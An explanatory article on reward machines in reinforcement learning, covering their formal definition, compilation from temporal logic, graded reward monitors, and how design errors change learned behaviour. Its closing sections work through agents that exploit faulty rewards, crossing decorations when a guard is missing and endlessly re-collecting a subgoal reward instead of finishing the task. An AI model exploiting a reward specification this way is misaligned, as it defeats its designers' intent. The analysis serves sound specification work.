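# Reward machines: specifying reinforcement learning tasks as finite-state machines, and what happens when the machine is wrong

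## What a reward machine is

In reinforcement learning, a reward machine is a finite-state machine that takes in the events an agent causes and outputs the reward for each step. A finite-state machine has a finite set of states and a rule for moving between them when an input arrives, so its current state can record something about the inputs so far. This lets a designer reward a delivery only if the pickup came first, or end the episode with no reward once the agent has broken a rule. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea. Its standard example is an office floor laid out as a grid, where the agent has to fetch coffee and bring it to the office without stepping on any decorations. Reward machines are useful because the agent learns to do what the machine rewards,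 but this also means that a mistake in the machine can teach the agent the wrong behavior.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces every such problem to these three signals. In the office, the state is the square the agent is standing on, and the actions are steps north, south, east and west. The agent picks up coffee by reaching a coffee station, picks up mail by reaching the mail room, and breaks a decoration by stepping on it. Four other squares are labelled A to D for patrol tasks.

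The agent acts according to a policy $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, a tuple $\langle S, A, r, p, \gamma \rangle$ of states, actions, a reward function $r(s,a,s')$, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know $r$ or $p$ at the start and has to learn from the results of its actions.

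Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards in an episode (one run of the task), with later rewards multiplied by powers of the discount factor:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Discounting gives an agent a reason to finish a task sooner, even when the reward doesn't depend on speed. *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (McIlraith, 2021) shows a map on which the best coffee delivery takes 13 steps. If the only reward is a 1 on the last step and $\gamma = 0.9$, that route has a return of $0.9^{12}$, about 0.28, while a route four steps longer has a return of about 0.19. With $\gamma = 1$, the two routes would have the same return.

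### Why the agent's position is not enough

A reward function is Markovian when the reward for a step depends only on the state before it, the action, and the state after it. A function that rewards the agent for visiting the office only if it collected coffee first is not Markovian when the state is just the agent's position.

Suppose a corridor square has a coffee station to the west and the office to the east. Stepping east into the office is the same transition whether or not the agent has coffee, so $r(s,a,s')$ must return the same number in both cases. If that number is 1, the agent's best plan is to walk straight into the office and ignore the coffee. If it is 0, the agent gets no reward to learn from. The designer could instead give a reward of 1 or 0 according to the history while still showing the agent only its square, but then the reward looks random to the agent, and what it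 learns depends on how often it happened to be carrying coffee. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should make coffee only on request. Depending on the frequency of requests and the cost of the coffee, the robot may learn never to make coffee, or to make it all the time whether or not anyone asks.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove described this problem before reward machines existed. Their 1996 planning paper, *Rewarding Behaviors*, used nearly the same example, a coffee delivery that earns a reward only if a request came before it. They pointed out that standard optimisation methods, most of which are based on Bellman's dynamic programming, do not work on such rewards, because those methods assign a value to each state and here the value depends on how the agent got there. Searching over policies that map whole histories to actions would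 avoid this problem but require a great deal of computation. Enlarging the state to include the relevant part of the history requires less.

For coffee delivery, the relevant part is whether the agent has collected coffee yet, which a single yes-or-no variable can record. Adding this variable to the state makes the reward Markovian again, so whether a reward is Markovian depends on the choice of state as well as on the reward. On harder tasks, Bacchus and colleagues thought that finding a good enlargement of the state by hand took "considerable cleverness", especially if it had to be small. They built an algorithm that derives one from formulas of temporal logic, a logic for statements about when things happen. In a reward machine, the machine state provides this enlargement.

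### Events, labels and the labelling function

At each step, the machine receives only the truth values of a short list of named events, called propositions, rather than the raw environment. The office environment has eight propositions: coffee, mail, office, decoration, A, B, C and D. The label for a step is the set of propositions true at that step. A step onto the coffee station has the label {coffee}, and a step onto plain floor has the empty label { }. Eight propositions allow $2^8 = 256$ labels, but only nine occur on this map because each square has at most one mark.

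The labelling function $L: S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$ assigns a label to each step, where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of propositions and $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ is the set of all its subsets. On a grid, it looks up which mark, if any, is on the square the agent just reached. On a physical robot, it would be a set of detectors running on camera images or other sensor data, and the theory assumes that the detectors are correct. The sequence of labels from one episode is the trace. If the machine outputs plain numbers, the trace determines every reward in that episode.

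### The formal definition

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a reward machine as a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$:

- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, and $u_0$ in $U$ is the one where every episode starts.
- $F$ is a finite set of terminal states, separate from $U$. Reaching one ends the episode. A task that never ends has an empty $F$.
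- $\delta_u: U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$ is the state-transition function. Given the current machine state and a label, it returns the next machine state.
- $\delta_r: U \to [S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}]$ is the state-reward function. Given the current machine state, it returns a whole reward function, which then gives a number for the environment step.

The last item is more general than most tasks need. In a simple reward machine, $\delta_r: U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$ maps the machine state and the label directly to a number. Any simple machine is also a reward machine in the full sense, since for each machine state one can define a reward function that looks up the label of a step and returns that number.

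The full form is needed when the reward depends on something the labels don't capture. In one of the same paper's experiments, a simulated running robot gets 1000 for each lap between two points and loses a small amount on every step, depending on how much force it applies at its joints. The force is a continuous quantity in the action, so a finite set of labels cannot represent it. The reward for coffee delivery depends only on the labels, so the simple form is enough.

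### The machine for coffee delivery

Writing out $\delta_u$ for every label would be tedious, so designers draw the machine as a graph. Each edge has a reward and a guard, a logical condition on the label. The machine takes the edge whose guard is true. The machine for "deliver coffee to the office without stepping on a decoration" has four states. It is in $u_0$ before the agent has coffee and in $u_1$ after. The other two states are terminal, an accepting one for success and a rejecting one for failure.

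| Machine state | Guard | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | no coffee, no decoration | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | coffee, no decoration | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | decoration | rejecting | 0 |
| $u_1$ | no office, no decoration | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | office, no decoration | accepting | 1 |
| $u_1$ | decoration | rejecting | 0 |

Exactly one of the three guards out of each working state is true for any label. This is necessary because $\delta_u$ is a function, which maps each pair of machine state and label to one next state.

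The agent now starts in the same corridor square, with the coffee station to its west and the office to its east, and wanders into the office first. It then goes to the coffee station and back to the office, so the trace is {office}, { }, {coffee}, { }, {office}.

| Step | Label | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {office} | $u_0$ | $u_0$ | 0 |
| 2 | { } | $u_0$ | $u_0$ | 0 |
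| 3 | {coffee} | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | { } | $u_1$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 5 | {office} | $u_1$ | accepting | 1 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $0.9^4$, about 0.66. Steps 1 and 5 are the same move, east from the corridor into the office, with the same label. The reward is 0 at step 1 and 1 at step 5 only because the machine state differs.

As an example of failure, suppose a decoration stands just north of the corridor square. The agent goes west to the coffee station, and the label {coffee} moves the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$ with reward 0. The agent steps back into the corridor, where the empty label leaves the machine in $u_1$, again with reward 0. When the agent then steps north, the label {decoration} moves the machine to the rejecting state, and the episode ends with reward 0. The return is 0 even though the agent has the coffee.

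So in this version, an agent that breaks a decoration loses only the reward of 1 it might still have earned, and an agent that stands still forever gets the same return as one that walks into a vase. Alechina and Logan's *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides on reward machines, instead puts a negative reward on the edge into a rejecting state, with minus infinity as the example. The formal definition doesn't rank the two endings. Both are members of $F$, "accepting" and "rejecting" are the designer's names for them, and any difference in how good they are for the agent has to come from the rewards on the edges.

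### The product

The agent still needs a state in which all this is Markovian. The construction is to pair each environment state $s$ with each machine state $u$ and let the agent see the pair. The resulting decision process is the product. When the agent takes action $a$ in the pair $\langle s, u \rangle$, the environment moves to $s'$ with its usual probability, and the machine state follows from the label:

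$$p'(\langle s', u' \rangle \mid \langle s, u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s'|s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the simple form, the reward for the step is $\delta_r(u, L(s,a,s'))$. It depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so it satisfies the Markov property. In the corridor example, the two eastward moves into the office now start from different states, $\langle \text{corridor}, u_0 \rangle$ and $\langle \text{corridor}, u_1 \rangle$, so an ordinary reward function can give them different rewards. The machine is deterministic, so all randomness in the product comes from the environment.

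Seeing the pair also changes what the agent can do. In the corridor, it should go west before it has the coffee and east afterwards. A policy over pairs can do this and delivers on the third step, for a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. A policy over squares has to behave the same way both times, so it never delivers if it always picks the same direction. The best it can do is choose west or east with equal probability each time it is in the corridor, and step straight back from either end. Its expected return is then about 0.57 (calculated here as an illustration), even though the machine rewards the agent correctly throughout.

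Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy has the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore run on the product unmodified, and one guaranteed to find the best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process keeps that guarantee. Tabular Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table of estimated returns for each state and action. The only change is that the table needs an entry for each combination of environment state, machine state and action.

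Pairing map squares with machine states gives the agent more to learn. A map of 100 squares with two working machine states gives 200 pairs to learn about, and a machine with twenty states would give 2,000. This approach also leaves some of the machine's information unused. As Alechina and Logan put it, the agent cannot "look ahead" in the machine, so it finds out that picking up the mail completes part of the task only when it happens to pick up the mail. Faster training methods use the machine's graph directly.

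### Where the idea came from

The case for reward machines in the 2018 paper rests on the fact that somebody has to program the reward function, even when the agent is a robot in the real world. The standard set-up hides that program from the agent, which can only try actions and observe the resulting rewards. The transition probabilities may well be unknown to everyone, but a person wrote the reward function, so hiding its structure from the agent needlessly discards information.

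McIlraith illustrates this with a few lines of code for another office task, visiting A, B, C and D in order. A global counter starts at 0. If the counter is 0 and the agent is at A, the counter becomes 1; if it is 1 and the agent is at B, it becomes 2; and so on until D, where the counter resets to 0 and the function returns 1. The equivalent reward machine has four states, one for each value of the counter, and the if-statements become its edges. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2019) show the same program and machine side by side in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. A programmer who writes a reward function with a few flags has, in effect, written a reward machine, but in a form the learning algorithm cannot use.

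Others had turned task descriptions into automata before 2018. A popular approach was to write the task in linear temporal logic, translate the formula into a finite-state machine, reward the agent when the machine reached an accepting state, and train on the product of the machine and the environment. Reward machines don't have to start from a formula, and they let the designer attach different rewards to different parts of the task. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a recent thesis, describes this as the difference between a declarative objective, which states what should happen, and a procedural one, which specifies how the agent is rewarded along the way. It also notes that such machines can express only what regular expressions can. They can't do unbounded counting, for example.

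The definition above comes from the longer follow-up paper, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2022, and differs a little from the 2018 original. The original machines had no terminal states, so the coffee task needed two extra ordinary states, one for "delivered" and one for "broke something", in which the machine looped forever with a reward of 0. The 2018 definition attached rewards to transitions between machine states, whereas the later full definition attaches them to the states themselves. Its labelling function used only the state the agent had just reached, while the later one uses the whole step.

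### Where an error can sit

One small change between the two papers is easy to miss. In the 2018 coffee machine, the guard on the final edge was "office" and nothing else, and the paper spells out that the other propositions do not matter there. The later version has "office and no decoration". Under the old guard, a step with the label {office, decoration} pays 1, so an agent could break a decoration while delivering the coffee and collect the full reward for it. On the original map this never happens, since no square carries both marks. Put a vase in the office doorway and the two machines reward different behaviour. (The looser guard is still around: Alechina and Logan use it on the last edge of their coffee-and-mail machine, where it is harmless for the same reason.)

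That error was in a guard, which is part of the graph of states and edges. A missing state is a more serious error. If a designer merges $u_0$ and $u_1$, the machine can't record whether the agent has picked up the coffee, so it rewards either every office visit or none. The reward values can be wrong even when the graph is correct. Swapping the 1 and the 0 on two edges out of $u_1$ makes the machine reward the agent for picking up coffee and then smashing something. The labelling function can also be wrong when both the graph and the reward values are correct. A detector that reports "office" one square early sends the machine to its accepting state while the coffee is still in the corridor.

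Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a designer may forget to penalise some side effect, or that an agent may find an unintended way to collect reward, and they write that reward machines "in general do not address this problem". A reward machine is faulty if its highest-reward behaviour is not the behaviour the designer wanted. The product construction doesn't help either, because its equivalence result holds for every reward machine, including faulty ones. An algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy will therefore find the best policy for the faulty machine.

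## Writing a reward machine by hand or from temporal logic

A designer can write a reward machine's states, guards and rewards by hand, or write a formula in temporal logic and have a program build the machine from it. A designer working by hand chooses the propositions, lists what the machine has to remember, makes one state for each remembered situation, writes the guards, assigns the rewards and decides what ends the episode. Starting from a formula involves the same decisions but makes some of them easy to miss.

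### Propositions and memory

The designer defines the propositions first because the agent's raw observations are often unsuitable for writing rules. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that sees pixels. Nobody can write "coffee, then office" as a condition on pixels, so the designer has to choose a vocabulary and build detectors for it.

A proposition can name an event or a lasting condition, and this choice determines whether the machine or the environment state stores the memory. In the coffee machine, "coffee" is an event, so the machine needs two working states to remember it. If the environment state already includes what the agent is carrying, the designer can use the proposition "holding coffee" instead. The machine then needs only one working state, with a guard that gives reward for "office and holding coffee and no decoration".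 This version also correctly withholds the reward if the coffee spills on the way, whereas the event version stays in $u_1$ and rewards the delivery of an empty cup. But it needs a detector that correctly reports whether the agent still has coffee at the moment of delivery, while the event version only needs to detect a pickup. Every extra proposition doubles the number of possible labels, so it's worth leaving out any that no guard will use.

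Two histories need separate machine states if and only if some future would earn different rewards after one than after the other. The coffee machine's $u_0$ and $u_1$ meet this condition. A second visit to the coffee station doesn't change future rewards, and neither does going to the office too early, so the machine doesn't need states to record them.

### How strict to be about order

A reward machine can fix the order of subgoals or leave it open. In a Minecraft-like grid world, the task "make bridge" requires the agent to collect iron and wood and then visit the factory. Policy sketches, an earlier task format, allowed only a fixed sequence of subgoals. When Toro Icarte and colleagues rewrote these tasks as reward machines, they removed the unnecessary orderings, so the agent can collect iron and wood in either order.

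A machine for collecting iron, then wood, then going to the factory has three working states: nothing yet, iron only, and both iron and wood. If the agent can collect iron and wood in either order, the machine needs a fourth state for wood only. With ten materials to collect before the factory, a fixed order takes 11 working states, while a free order takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, one for each set of materials the agent might have. Many tasks fix only part of the order. To make a bed, the agent gets wood and then uses the toolshed, picks up grass at any point along the way, and finally uses the workbench. This takes six working states, because each of the three stages of the wood and toolshed sequence can occur with or without grass. Fixing the full order would take four.

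A fixed order leaves the agent fewer situations to learn about, but the agent gets no credit for wood it picks up before the iron, even if the wood was on the way to the iron. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue for free order using a machine for delivering both coffee and mail, where the agent can learn to fetch whichever is closer first. I would fix an order only when the task requires it, or when a machine that allows any order gets too big.

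The designer also has to decide how the machine responds to events that aren't next on the list. Another of their test environments is a box of moving coloured balls. In a task like "red then green", the agent may touch other colours along the way. In "red strict-then green", touching any other colour fails the task. The English phrase "red, then green" could describe either task. Their machines differ only in whether the guard for the other colours leads back to the same state or to the rejecting one.

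The designer also has to decide how the guards handle labels that contain two events at once. In the free bridge machine, the label {iron, wood} should lead straight from "nothing yet" to "iron and wood". A designer who thinks about one event at a time will leave that edge out. Gaps and overlaps between guards are common enough to be worth checking for before training.

### Rewards along the way

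The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 for everything else. It is hard to misread, but the agent may wander for a long time before it first receives the 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues gave their simulated running robot a second task, in which it passes a series of markers and gets a reward only at the last one. They describe this task as challenging for a standard algorithm because the reward is so sparse.

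Paying for subgoals gives the agent something to learn from earlier, but it can also change which behaviour is best. As an illustration, take the 13-step and 17-step deliveries from the discounting example again, and suppose that they use different coffee stations. The station on the slower route is 3 steps from the start, and the one on the faster route is 8 steps away. With $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Reward scheme | Near station, 17 steps | Far station, 13 steps |
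|---|---|---|
| 1 on delivery | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 on pickup, 1 on delivery | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The designer added the 0.5 as a hint, but it makes the slower delivery earn more reward. Potential-based shaping gives hints without this side effect by calculating the extra reward from a value assigned to each state.

### What ends the episode

When the agent breaks a decoration, the reward machine can either end the episode or apply a penalty and let the agent continue. If the episode ends with reward 0, as in the machine above, the agent never gains by breaking a decoration while it can still earn a delivery reward. With a penalty, the best route depends on the penalty's size. Suppose the clean route takes 17 steps and a shortcut takes 13 but crosses a decoration on step 6. The shortcut gains about 0.097 in discounted delivery reward and loses $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ times the penalty. The break-even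 penalty is therefore about 0.16, so the agent breaks the decoration if the penalty is 0.1 but goes around it if the penalty is 0.2.

A penalty makes sense if the designer would accept a broken vase to save some amount of time. It also keeps episodes going early in training, when an agent moving at random might otherwise hit a decoration before it ever finds the office. If no amount of time saved would justify breaking the rule, ending the episode is safer, although a rejecting state can have odd effects when the machine also penalizes time.

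Adalat and Belardinelli (2026), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, let the episode continue after a violation but fix every later reward at zero or at a negative constant. In a reward machine, this takes one extra state that loops to itself forever. The approach is meant for hazards that don't stop the agent, such as a self-driving car running a red light, where the agent shouldn't be able to recover a positive return.

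### Compiling a formula

Linear temporal logic on finite traces, LTLf, adds operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". It suits episodes because they end. Each operator is true or false at a given step of a trace:

- $F\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ is true at this step or some later one.
- $G\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ is true at this step and every later one.
- $X\varphi$ ("next"): there is a next step, and $\varphi$ is true there.
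- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ ("until"): $\psi$ is true now or later, and $\varphi$ is true at every step before that.

The coffee task, "eventually coffee and later office, and never a decoration", becomes

$$F(\text{coffee} \wedge X F\,\text{office}) \wedge G\,\neg\text{decoration}$$

The next step is to turn the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts or rejects a sequence instead of paying for it. For a small formula one can do this by hand, by asking after each label what the rest of the episode still has to satisfy. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, credit this technique, called progression, to Bacchus and Kabanza. After a step onto plain floor, the whole formula is still outstanding. After {coffee}, only $F\,\text{office}$ and the ban on decorations remain. Each distinct remainder becomes a state:

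| State | What the rest must satisfy | Next state, no decoration | Next state, decoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | the whole formula | $q_1$ if coffee, otherwise $q_0$ | $q_3$ |
| $q_1$ | $F\,\text{office} \wedge G\,\neg\text{decoration}$ | $q_2$ if office, otherwise $q_1$ | $q_3$ |
| $q_2$ (accepting) | $G\,\neg\text{decoration}$ | $q_2$ | $q_3$ |
| $q_3$ | false | $q_3$ | $q_3$ |

A state is accepting if the formula would be true of an episode that ended there. To get a reward machine, the designer gives a reward of 1 for the first entry into $q_2$ and 0 for every other transition, and makes $q_2$ and $q_3$ terminal. The result is the hand-written coffee machine, with $q_0$ and $q_1$ as $u_0$ and $u_1$. *Skill Machines* (2022) also gives 1 for accepting transitions and 0 otherwise.

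The $X$ in the formula is easy to leave out when translating "coffee and later office". Without it, the formula becomes $F(\text{coffee} \wedge F\,\text{office})$, which a single step with the label {coffee, office} satisfies, because "eventually" includes the present. Adalat and Belardinelli's example of an automaton has this feature. Their formula is $\neg a\,U\,(a \wedge F b)$, and an edge runs straight from the start to the accepting state for labels that contain both $a$ and $b$. On the office map no square carries two marks, so the coffee formulas with and without $X$ reward the same behaviour. If someone installs a coffee machine in the office, they reward different behaviour. Even then, the version with $X$ only makes the agent wait, because if it stays on that square for one more step, "office" is true again and the machine gives the reward. The designer has to decide whether that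 should count as a delivery.

The other trap is in the row for $q_2$. Delivering the coffee doesn't make the formula permanently true, because breaking a decoration afterwards moves the machine from $q_2$ to $q_3$ and makes the formula false. If the episode continued after the delivery, the agent would already have its reward of 1 and could break decorations without penalty. Ending the episode on success removes the problem, because the trace then stops while the formula is true. Ending it there also matters for machines that attach the reward to the accepting state itself, as Adalat and Belardinelli's yes-or-no version does. Such a machine gives the reward again on every step spent in that state, so a delivery on step 5 of a 100-step episode would earn the reward 96 times.

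Sometimes the episode can't end on delivery, for example because the robot has to drive back to its dock. The designer can then keep $q_2$ as a working state and put a penalty on the edge to $q_3$, or pay only on the last step, which requires a signal that the episode is over. A designer who doesn't care about decorations after delivery should write a different formula:

$$\neg d\;U\;(c \wedge \neg d \wedge X(\neg d\;U\;(o \wedge \neg d)))$$

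Here $c$, $o$ and $d$ stand for coffee, office and decoration. This formula is co-safe, meaning that once it becomes true, it stays true whatever happens next. It's harder to read than the original, but it describes what the machine with a terminal $q_2$ actually rewards.

Pure prohibitions need a different reward scheme. Camacho and colleagues translate "always avoid zombies" as $G\,\neg\text{near\_zombie}$. Its automaton starts in the accepting state because the agent has not yet met a zombie, so the designer can't reward the agent for first entering that state and has to reward each safe step or penalize the violation instead. They translate "if it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight" as $G(\text{is\_night} \rightarrow \text{at\_shelter})$. This is stricter than the English might suggest, because an agent that is outside the shed when night falls breaks the rule even if it sets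 off for the shed immediately.

### One target for many languages

*LTL and Beyond* argues that reward machines should be the common format into which people translate other task languages. No one language suits every task. Some rules are short in temporal logic, others are easier to write as regular expressions, and planning researchers have their own goal languages. If each language needed its own learning algorithms, five languages and four methods would require twenty implementations. Translating every language into reward machines would reduce that to nine, with five translators and four learning algorithms.

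This works because of an old result in automata theory: deterministic finite automata recognise exactly the regular languages, which are the sets of sequences that regular expressions can describe. So if the formulas of a task language describe regular languages, they can be converted to automata, and then to reward machines by adding rewards. The coffee task can also be written as a regular expression over labels, $N^*\,C\,M^*\,O$, where $N$ is any label without coffee, $C$ any label with coffee, $M$ any label without office and $O$ any label with office. None of these labels may include decorations, and the star means "any number of times". This expression compiles to the same machine as the LTLf formula. Camacho and colleagues add that rewards specified in different languages can be combined this way, and that controlled subsets of English could in principle be another input.

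Some later work has taken up the proposal. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) adopts reward machines as its task format partly because they cover both LTLf and regular expressions. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that a tool by Middleton and colleagues supports some of the translations. However, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* notes that reward machines cannot express some formulas about runs that never end.

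The more practical worry is the size of the automaton. Translating an LTLf formula into a deterministic automaton takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, which means the exponent grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Camacho and colleagues cite existing tools for this translation and say that those for the closely related safe and co-safe formulas work well in practice. But Brindise and colleagues list the computation needed to build automata as one reason why practical examples of this kind of work are typically limited to simple tasks, such as reaching one place while avoiding another.

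I find the case for a common format convincing as software engineering, but the format does less to ensure correctness. A translator preserves the meaning of the formula, so a designer who forgot the $X$ operator gets a machine that rewards the wrong behavior.

### Graded reward from a formula

A machine compiled in this way gives no reward until the whole formula is true. Adalat and Belardinelli replace true and false with numbers between 0 and 1. For example, "office" might have the value 0.9 when the agent is one square away from the office. "Not" becomes one minus the value, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "eventually" takes the largest value over time, and "always" takes the smallest. The resulting machine, which they call a quantitative reward monitor, is a finite-state machine with registers that store running maxima and minima. On each step, it gives a reward equal to the formula's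 current value times a weight.

For example, suppose an agent's closeness to the office is 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and then 0.4. "Eventually office" gives rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, because the reward is the highest value so far. "Always office" gives 0.2 on every step, because the reward is the lowest value so far. "Eventually always office" gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, which is the current closeness at each step. This is because on a finite trace something is eventually always true exactly when it is true on the last step, and for a running monitor the last step is the current one.

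The monitor grows only linearly with the formula, avoiding the doubly exponential blow-up, because its memory is moved into the registers. Its states change in a fixed sequence regardless of the labels, so they don't record whether the agent has picked up the coffee. Adalat and Belardinelli's product nevertheless pairs the environment state with the monitor state and leaves out the registers. Their proof that a policy over these pairs is enough assumes that the pair determines the reward, which in general it doesn't. On the coffee task, the agent would also need to see the registers.

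Graded reward can also discourage an agent from finishing the task when success ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that stays forever at closeness 0.9 gets a return of 9, while one that steps into the office and ends the episode at once gets 1. A designer would need to add a delivery bonus large enough to outweigh the return from waiting.

The experiments cover twelve standard environments and compare the quantitative monitor with a yes-or-no monitor and with each environment's hand-written reward. The score is "task completion", a number from 0 to 1 that the agent never sees, measured at the end of each episode and averaged over training. The grid worlds had 500 runs of 2,000 episodes each. The others had 10 runs each, of 500,000 steps or, for Pendulum, a million. An extended version of the paper, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), lists the formulas, which turn out to matter for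 reading the results:

| Environment | Hand-written | Yes-or-no | Quantitative | What changed between the two monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% | graded labels, an added reward for speed, a higher goal weight |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% | graded labels, an added reward for speed |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% | graded labels only |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% | graded labels only |
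| Cartpole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% | graded labels only |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% | nothing: both used yes-or-no labels |

The quantitative monitor outperformed the yes-or-no monitor in eleven of the twelve environments. The exception, Frozen Lake, contradicts the paper's claim that the quantitative monitor always does at least as well. The two monitors should give the same rewards in Frozen Lake, so the difference there should not come from grading, and some of the differences in other environments may not either. Compared with the hand-written rewards, the quantitative monitor did clearly better in Mountain Car and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, equally well in Frozen Lake, and worse in the other nine.

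The large Acrobot gain is weaker evidence for graded labels than it looks, because the formulas and weights changed along with the labels. Pendulum, Bipedal Walker and Cartpole are better comparisons, with gains of about 27, 7 and 2 percentage points. Even these comparisons favour the graded version. Task completion in Bipedal Walker is half uprightness and half smoothness, the same two quantities that the quantitative monitor rewards, and it doesn't measure whether the robot gets anywhere. In Pendulum, the yes-or-no label for "upright" is true only when the cosine of the angle is exactly 1, which a swinging pendulum will rarely hit. A tolerance of a few degrees would have made the comparison fairer. Graded labels probably help when the designer has a good measure of progress, but these experiments don't establish by how much.

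Brindise and colleagues base partial credit on the formula's structure, so they don't need a measure of distance. As the episode runs, they track whether each part of the formula is true, false or still open. For "eventually key A and eventually key B", an agent that has picked up key A has made the first half true, while the second half and the whole formula remain open. A designer could reward the agent for each part as it becomes true. They present this as groundwork and haven't yet tested it in training.

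## How errors in the machine change what the agent learns

Some errors in a reward machine change which behaviour earns the highest return, so an agent that learns well will learn the wrong behaviour. Others leave the best behaviour unchanged but make it harder to find, and some have no effect. The designer can tell these apart by comparing the best policies under the machine as written with those under the intended machine.

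The examples below introduce different errors into the coffee machine. They use $\gamma = 0.9$, and their numbers are illustrative, not published results. Most use the same building, where the coffee station is 2 steps from the start. The office is 6 steps from the station if the agent walks over a decoration and 10 if it goes around. A delivery therefore takes 8 or 12 steps, and the short route crosses the decoration on step 4. Under the correct machine, the short route returns 0 because the episode ends at the decoration, and the safe route returns $0.9^{11} = 0.314$.

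### A missing guard

If the designer forgets about decorations when writing the rows for $u_1$, the machine stays in $u_1$ on any label without "office" and gives a reward of 1 on any label with it. The reward then treats the decoration like plain floor. The short route now returns $0.9^7 = 0.478$, which is more than 0.314, so the agent learns to walk over the decoration.

The agent might cross a decoration even when doing so saves no time. If two routes to the office were equally long and only one crossed a decoration, both would have the same return, so the agent might settle on either.

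It also matters which rows are wrong. If the designer forgot decorations only in the rows for $u_0$, the agent in this building would still take the safe route, because it would already have the coffee before it could reach the decoration. The same machine would fail in a building with a decoration between the start and the coffee station.

### A penalty that is too small

A designer who replaces the rejecting state with a penalty $P$ has to set it above a break-even value, as in the shortcut example of the previous section. In this building the penalty falls on step 4, so its discounted cost is $0.9^3 P = 0.729P$, and the short route is still the better one as long as

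$$0.478 - 0.729P > 0.314,$$

which means as long as $P$ is below about 0.226.

| Penalty | Short route | Safe route | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.332 | 0.314 | to break the decoration |
| 0.25 | 0.296 | 0.314 | to go around |

A designer who tries both values will keep 0.25, but that penalty is only right for the building's current layout. If someone locks a door and the safe route grows to 16 steps, the break-even penalty rises to about 0.37, and an agent retrained with the same machine will break the decoration. Moving the decoration from step 4 to step 6 of the short route also makes 0.25 too small, because the discount shrinks the later penalty more and raises the break-even to about 0.28.

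Sometimes no penalty is large enough. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, describe an agent with two actions. The first takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The second takes it to the goal without touching a bad state, except that with probability $p$ it slips into a bad state and stays there forever. The designer wants the agent to maximise its chance of reaching the goal without ever touching a bad state, so the second action is right whenever $p$ is below 1. With a discount of 0.8, a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty $r$ for every step in a bad state, the agent prefers the second action only if

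$$r(1 - 5p) > 0.8p.$$

At $p = 0.1$ the penalty has to exceed 0.16. At $p = 0.3$ the left side is negative for every positive penalty, so none works. A larger penalty increases the loss from the single bad step, but it adds more to the expected loss from the small chance of being stuck in a bad state forever.

Littman and colleagues solve this by tracking whether the agent has already entered a bad state, so that only the first entry counts. In a reward machine, the rejecting state serves this purpose. If the first bad state ends the episode with reward 0, the first action returns 0 and the second returns $0.8(1-p)$, which is higher for every $p$ below 1.

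### A subgoal that pays more than once

To help the agent along, a designer might add a reward of 0.2 for picking up coffee. If the designer adds it to the guard "coffee" in both working states, the agent can earn it again by stepping off the coffee station and back on, which takes two steps. Counted from the first pickup, doing this forever is worth

$$0.2 + 0.2(0.81) + 0.2(0.81)^2 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.81} \approx 1.05.$$

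If the clear path from the station to the office is 6 steps, delivering the coffee is worth $0.2 + 0.9^6 \approx 0.73$ from the same moment, so the agent never delivers it.

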